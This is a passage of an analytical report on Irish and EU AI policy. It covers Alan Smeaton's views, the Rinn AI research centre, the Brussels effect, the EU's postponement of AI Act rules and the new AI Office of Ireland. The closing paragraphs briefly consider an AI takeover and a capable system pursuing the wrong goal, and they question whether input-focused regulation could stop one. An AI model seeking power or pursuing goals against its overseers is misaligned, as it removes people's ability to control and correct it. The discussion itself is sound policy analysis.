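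AI PREMie is good evidence that Irish researchers can take an idea from the laboratory close to use in hospitals. It is weaker evidence for the national strategy or for Insight, because the tool won its public-sector award about a year before Insight described Maguire as having "recently joined".

### From the Research Nexus to Rinn AI

In *Augmenting Ireland*, published by IDA Ireland, the state agency that seeks to attract foreign investors, Smeaton spoke proudly of Ireland's record in AI research. He said the country had been doing AI for more than 20 years, though it was often called data analytics. The government had promised in the Refresh to link the existing centres through the National AI Research Nexus.

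No organisation of that name is known to have opened. In June 2026 the government instead announced Rinn AI, a national centre that replaces Insight and ADAPT. It belongs to a network of seven new centres called Rinn, the Irish word for a headland. According to Research Ireland, Rinn AI began work on 1 July 2026 and will receive €121.8 million over eight years, the largest share of the network's €460 million.

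Five universities lead the centre: Dublin City University, Galway, Trinity College Dublin, University College Cork and University College Dublin. Engineers Ireland's *DCU to co-lead €120m national research centre for data and AI* names Noel O'Connor of Dublin City University as its director. He was previously chief executive of Insight. O'Connor (2026) writes in *Rinn AI* that the centre has fifteen member organisations, including all thirteen of Ireland's universities, and more than 288 senior researchers. His projections for the centre he directs are over €2 billion in economic impact, 6,000 jobs and 25 new companies.

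Rinn AI does much of what the Nexus was meant to do, since it brings the main research groups together in one centre. But Research Ireland presents it as fulfilling the 2026 digital strategy's promise to create a leading AI research centre, and neither Research Ireland nor O'Connor mentions the Nexus when introducing it. Officials may have turned the Nexus into Rinn AI or quietly dropped it. Either way, researchers got a centre with a budget twenty months after the Refresh, which is better than a coordinating body with no budget.

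The €121.8 million budget is modest for 288 researchers over eight years. Divided equally, it comes to about €53,000 each per year, roughly the cost of one junior colleague. Industry and other sources are supposed to add €500 million across the seven centres. It is unclear how much of the €121.8 million is new, because the state was already funding Insight and ADAPT.

Participants at the Leadership Forum asked the government to renew the Centres for Research Training, a programme that they said had produced at least 600 PhDs in AI-related fields but had now ended. The seven Rinn centres will train more than 800 PhDs. If Rinn AI trains a share of them proportional to its funding, it will train about 210 over eight years. This estimate is crude, and students can get funding elsewhere, but it suggests that Rinn AI alone will not replace the old programme.

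Times Higher Education's *Ireland invests €460m in new industry-focused research centres* (2026) reports that some academics fear Ireland's state funding is neglecting "blue-sky" research, which has no immediate application. Their concern is reasonable, given that more than 200 companies support the Rinn network.

### Computing power

The Forum's participants also warned that Ireland could fall behind other EU countries without sustained public investment in research, infrastructure and computing capacity. The hosts, ADAPT and Insight, had an obvious interest in research investment because they were research centres near the end of their funding. Evidence from outside the Forum supports the concern about computing. Before the Refresh, academics relied largely on the Irish Centre for High-End Computing. The €3.2 million it received on top of its normal budget across 2023 and 2024, according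 to a minister's statement recorded by the Houses of the Oireachtas (2024), is very little by the standards of modern AI.

The government announced two improvements within weeks of the Forum. It won a bid for an "AI Factory Antenna", which gives Irish users access to the EU's network of AI computing centres, and reached a hosting agreement for a new supercomputer. The government said in *Minister Lawless welcomes the successful outcome of the Irish AI Factory Antenna* that start-ups, smaller firms and public bodies would benefit. The hosting agreement was a step towards getting the supercomputer, and it is unclear whether the machine is running yet.

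Seoighe had told the June 2025 hearing that Ireland needs such partnerships because a small state cannot spend the "many, many millions" that AI research at this level requires. He said it could join a large European centre modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries fund together. Andrew Hines of University College Dublin complained in The Irish Times' *Ireland's AI crossroads* (2025) that Ireland's approach was "not a joined-up strategy in any way", and called for a national AI institute that would also coordinate infrastructure. Rinn AI, announced six months later, is a step towards the institute he wanted, but it does not address his other complaint, that the best computers are no use if researchers cannot get a visa or afford to live in Ireland.

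## Trustworthy AI and European regulation

Smeaton has been more hopeful about European regulation than about Irish school policy. In June 2025, at the first public hearing of the Oireachtas AI Committee, he argued that the EU could raise standards for AI far beyond its borders, because companies would find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere. The Irish news site Gript quotes his answers at length, so the argument is almost certainly his own.

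### One product for the whole world

Malcolm Byrne, the Fianna Fáil TD (member of parliament) who chairs the committee, feared that the US and China were heading in a different direction from Europe. He said China's ruling party allowed some uses of AI that the EU had banned, and asked how Europe could get its values applied globally.

Leavy answered, "I do not think we can." She thought Europe should aim to be the best in its class and lead by example, so that others might choose to copy an approach that worked.

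Smeaton was more optimistic because of what had happened with GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in force since 2018. Foreign companies must obey it to sell in Europe, and he said some had adopted its standards elsewhere because that was simpler than maintaining a separate European version. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. Smeaton hoped and expected that companies would respond to the EU AI Act in the same way, and asked who would want both a "ChatGPT Europe" and another ChatGPT for everyone else.

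A company will sell the same EU-compliant product worldwide only if building and maintaining a separate European version would cost more than applying the EU's rules outside Europe, counting both extra work and lost sales. It can also stay out of Europe altogether, which it will do if complying costs more than its European business is worth.

The figures in this example are invented. A company would pay €30 million a year to comply with the rules inside Europe, and another €40 million if it maintained a separate European version. The last three columns show the company's best choice and its gain or loss compared with not selling in Europe.

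| Invented case | European profit before these costs | Cost of EU rules elsewhere | One product | Two versions | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap rule, such as labelling AI images | €100m | €25m | +€45m | +€30m | One product |
| A rule against a popular feature | €100m | €90m | −€20m | +€30m | Two versions |
| The same rule, with fewer European customers | €60m | €90m | −€60m | −€10m | Stay out |

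Smeaton is therefore likely to be right about rules that cost companies little to follow, and wrong about rules that threaten how they make money. The history of GDPR fits this. In 2018 Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. The same year, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, putting them beyond the law's reach. Facebook made its money from advertising based on personal data, so it had much more to lose than Microsoft.

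Several companies treated Europe differently when they released AI products in 2025. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU that spring, about five months after the American launch. Meta launched its AI assistant in Europe in March, a year and a half after the US, and at first left out features such as image generation. This limited version was close to the "ChatGPT Europe" that Smeaton thought nobody would want to build. In April Meta released its Llama 4 models under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU, although they could still use products that others built with the models.

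These cases are weaker evidence against him than they seem. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta's assistant had run into trouble over data protection, so neither case shows how companies will respond to the AI Act. Both companies eventually brought the products to Europe. Companies that apply EU rules everywhere without announcing it also don't get news coverage for it, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often companies treat Europe separately.

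Costs may still be shifting against Smeaton. If AI makes programming cheaper, a second version will cost less. The US federal government is also trying to override state AI laws, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Ireland's AI regulator role gets a hard look at Dublin Tech Summit*. If it succeeds, American companies will face fewer rules at home, and those that apply Europe's rules there will give up more.

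Leavy's doubts are justified in the case of governments. A Chinese police force that buys from a Chinese supplier has no European sales to lose, so the argument from costs does not apply to the uses of AI that worried Byrne. Leavy's own proposal would take longer to work, because Europe would first need to show that its rules had good results.

### The "sweet spot"

Smeaton also told the politicians to find the "sweet spot" between innovation and regulation, and to avoid the mistake made by "another part of the world". He thought Europeans characteristically welcome some control over many aspects of society, and advised Ireland to stay close to its EU partners on regulation. But he is not known to have said where the sweet spot lies, for instance which uses of AI need stricter rules, so ministers could cite him in support of almost any policy that isn't extreme.

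The phrase also implies that a country must give up some innovation to get more regulation. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, considers that a false choice. Byrne took a similar position in The Journal in December 2025, on the day his committee published its first report. He called regulation and innovation "complementary", saying that clear guardrails help companies develop new goods and services. It is unclear how much the committee's report relied on Smeaton's GDPR argument.

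Byrne's point holds for some rules. A start-up unsure whether its product is legal may prefer a strict rule to a vague one, because investors can plan around the strict one. Other rules do involve a trade-off, since a company that must document and test a system before selling it will take longer to bring it to market. Smeaton's phrase is more useful if politicians apply it to one rule at a time.

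### The EU postpones its own rules

Smeaton described European rules as a bar that companies would raise their standards to meet. He did not discuss what would happen if the EU changed those rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postponed many of the AI Act's strictest rules, came into effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply. The table gives the main changes, as listed in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

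| Obligation | Original deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one working regulatory sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
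| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026), the EU loosened some rules but also banned AI tools that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Companies had to comply with the ban by 2 December 2026. Since August, regulators have also been able to enforce the Act's existing bans, most of its transparency rules and some of its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

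Nobody can test Smeaton's prediction on the high-risk rules before December 2027, but the transparency rules offer a first fair test. About 190 organisations signed a code of practice on AI-generated content before the August deadline. Labelling is cheap, so if these companies label content only in Europe, they are unlikely to follow the more expensive high-risk rules elsewhere.

GDPR may change too. VideoParlament's *Paul Murphy on Irish role, AI harms and 'hallucinations' in law* (2026) summarises a warning by a Dr Dominguez that Europe could weaken Article 22, which restricts decisions made entirely by machines. She described a shift from strict prohibitions with exceptions towards broader permission. For now this could matter more than the delay to the AI Act because, as ComplexDiscovery points out, most organisations that use AI still deal mainly with GDPR.

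### An office that opened on time

The Irish government narrowly met its deadline for setting up a regulator. In September 2025 it promised a National AI Office by 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025). In May 2026 the office had a skeleton staff and officials were still preparing the law it needed, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'*.

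Ministers published the bill in June and rushed it through the Oireachtas without accepting any amendments. President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July (Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026)), and it took effect on 31 July, two days before the deadline. By then the government had renamed the body the AI Office of Ireland and chosen Paul Byrne, a former executive at the Medical Council, to run it. It appointed the board, including Smeaton, a few days later.

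In the Refresh, the government promised to make Ireland a leader in implementing the EU AI Act. Opening an office in the last week before a deadline is a modest start. The work is also unfinished, because the Department planned a second law for autumn 2026 to cover the EU's changes and other matters, and it is unclear whether it has published that bill.

Ireland has done better at making its views heard. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, suggested in 2025 that the country could use its EU presidency to host an AI summit. The Irish Times reported in October 2026 that one was under way in Dublin.

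The AI Office coordinates other regulators, gives them access to technical expertise and acts as the contact point for the European Commission and the public. Thirteen existing authorities supervise AI in their own fields. These authorities can start with a notice to a company, then prohibit or seize a product, and finally seek fines or a prosecution, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). Independent adjudicators and the courts oversee the process.

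Ireland will probably have less influence over the biggest AI companies than it has had under GDPR. James Geoghegan, a Fine Gael TD, told the June 2025 hearing that seven of the top eleven companies making large language models were based in Ireland. Under GDPR, the Irish data protection regulator often leads cases against companies based there on behalf of the whole EU. But the EU has centralised enforcement for general-purpose AI in the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The comparison with GDPR therefore works better for the EU than for Ireland, which will have little direct power over the model behind ChatGPT.

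Smaller companies may simply not know what the Act means for them. The Refresh promised a campaign to explain it to firms. Five weeks before the Irish office was due to open, Kitson (2026) wrote in *Ireland's AI Office is five weeks away* that most businesses had no idea what its arrival meant. That was a journalist's judgement rather than a survey result, but it doesn't suggest that the campaign succeeded.

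### The dispute over the enterprise department

The office is independent by law but comes under the Department of Enterprise, which is also responsible for attracting technology companies and encouraging firms to use AI. Critics think these roles conflict. According to eolas Magazine, the Oireachtas AI Committee wanted to avoid conflicts of interest between the state's own use and design of AI and its support for the regulators.

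Paul Murphy, a TD for the left-wing party People Before Profit, opposed the arrangement more strongly. VideoParlament's *Paul Murphy* carries his speech under a headline calling it a "dangerous gamble". He also complained that the government had allowed only two hours for a debate that belonged in committee.

Sinéad Gibney of the Social Democrats had made a broader version of the complaint in 2025, when Smyth set out her priorities to the committee. The Journal's *Minister says Irish jobs will be lost to AI* reports that Gibney quoted the Refresh's statement that most businesses using AI should expect "few, or no, obligations" under the Act. She thought Smyth's commitments were overwhelmingly about helping business and did too little about job losses, emissions and misinformation. Smyth replied that the EU's risk-based approach protected citizens.

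The quotation is less damning than Gibney implied, because the Act was designed to place most of its burden on risky uses. A café that writes its menu with a chatbot should have few obligations. Her stronger point was about priorities, and the government has since written the same priorities into the office's job description, which includes driving "AI innovation and adoption". Malcolm Byrne defends that approach, saying the office could not be a "thou shalt not" regulator and was meant to support businesses, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *'When data moves, privacy rights travel with it'*.

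A regulator can help companies comply and still enforce the law, and if it only punished mistakes, small firms would be unsure what the law required. A conflict would arise if the office had to act against a large employer that its parent department had spent years courting. Dividing the work among thirteen authorities limits that risk, because another regulator would usually take the case. But Matheson expected the government to give the AI Office its own enforcement powers, which would make the critics' concern more serious.

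Smeaton is not known to have commented on where the office should be placed. As a board member, he now shares responsibility for both of its aims, so any future praise he gives the office would not be independent.

### The missing sandbox

The Refresh committed the government to a regulatory sandbox. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor who sat on the AI Advisory Council with Smeaton, pressed for one at the Council's hearing on 24 June 2025. She argued that start-ups in particular would benefit from testing products under supervision, because they could get advice on complying with the Act and on risks such as biased algorithms (Trinity College Dublin's *Deirdre Ahern appearance at Joint Oireachtas Committee on AI* (2025)).

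The 2026 Act provides for sandboxes, but no Irish one is known to have opened yet. The government has not broken EU law, because the deadline has moved from August 2026 to August 2027. The Refresh set no deadline for opening one.

A long wait would still do harm because, if Ireland opened its sandbox on the last permitted day, start-ups would have only four months to use it before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems applied. The EU's AI Office may set up its own sandbox with priority for smaller companies, according to the European Parliament, but it does not have to.

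### What Smeaton thought the danger was

Smeaton explained the view of risk behind his support for regulation in an article for RTÉ in May 2024. He was concerned that big technology companies were deploying large language models without understanding them, which he blamed on economics. He was not worried that the models would "do planning and deduction and take over the world", and he thought machine reasoning was weak.

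Smeaton found the EU AI Act "comforting". He wrote that companies would no longer be able to use content they had no legal right to, and would have to provide an inventory of their training data and show how they dealt with bias in it. This overstates the Act. Companies that develop general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training content rather than an inventory, and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. The requirement to check training data for bias applies to high-risk systems, so it is among the rules the EU has postponed.

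Leavy described another danger at the 2025 hearing. The Irish Times reported that she was kept awake at night by the thought of "pernicious actors" using personalised AI content to sway voters and polarise society. She acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that such content had affected an election. In her scenario the AI would be doing what its users wanted, so the danger does not depend on a machine that plans for itself or a company that misunderstands its product.

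Smeaton's opinion of machine reasoning is badly out of date, as AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics and computer science. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

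Much of his advice did not depend on that opinion, though his 2023 forecast about which jobs were safe depended more on it. The GDPR argument is about business costs, and schools need guidance whether or not chatbots reason well. His worry about companies deploying systems they do not understand has become more pressing, since a more capable system can do more damage when it behaves unexpectedly.

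Weak reasoning is no longer a good reason for Smeaton's lack of concern about an AI takeover, because AI systems can now prove theorems, although a system that can do so will not necessarily seek power. He is not known to have returned to the question. The measures he welcomed in 2024 concern what goes into a model, namely copyright, training data and bias. They are suited to dealing with careless companies, but would do little to stop a capable system from pursuing the wrong goal.
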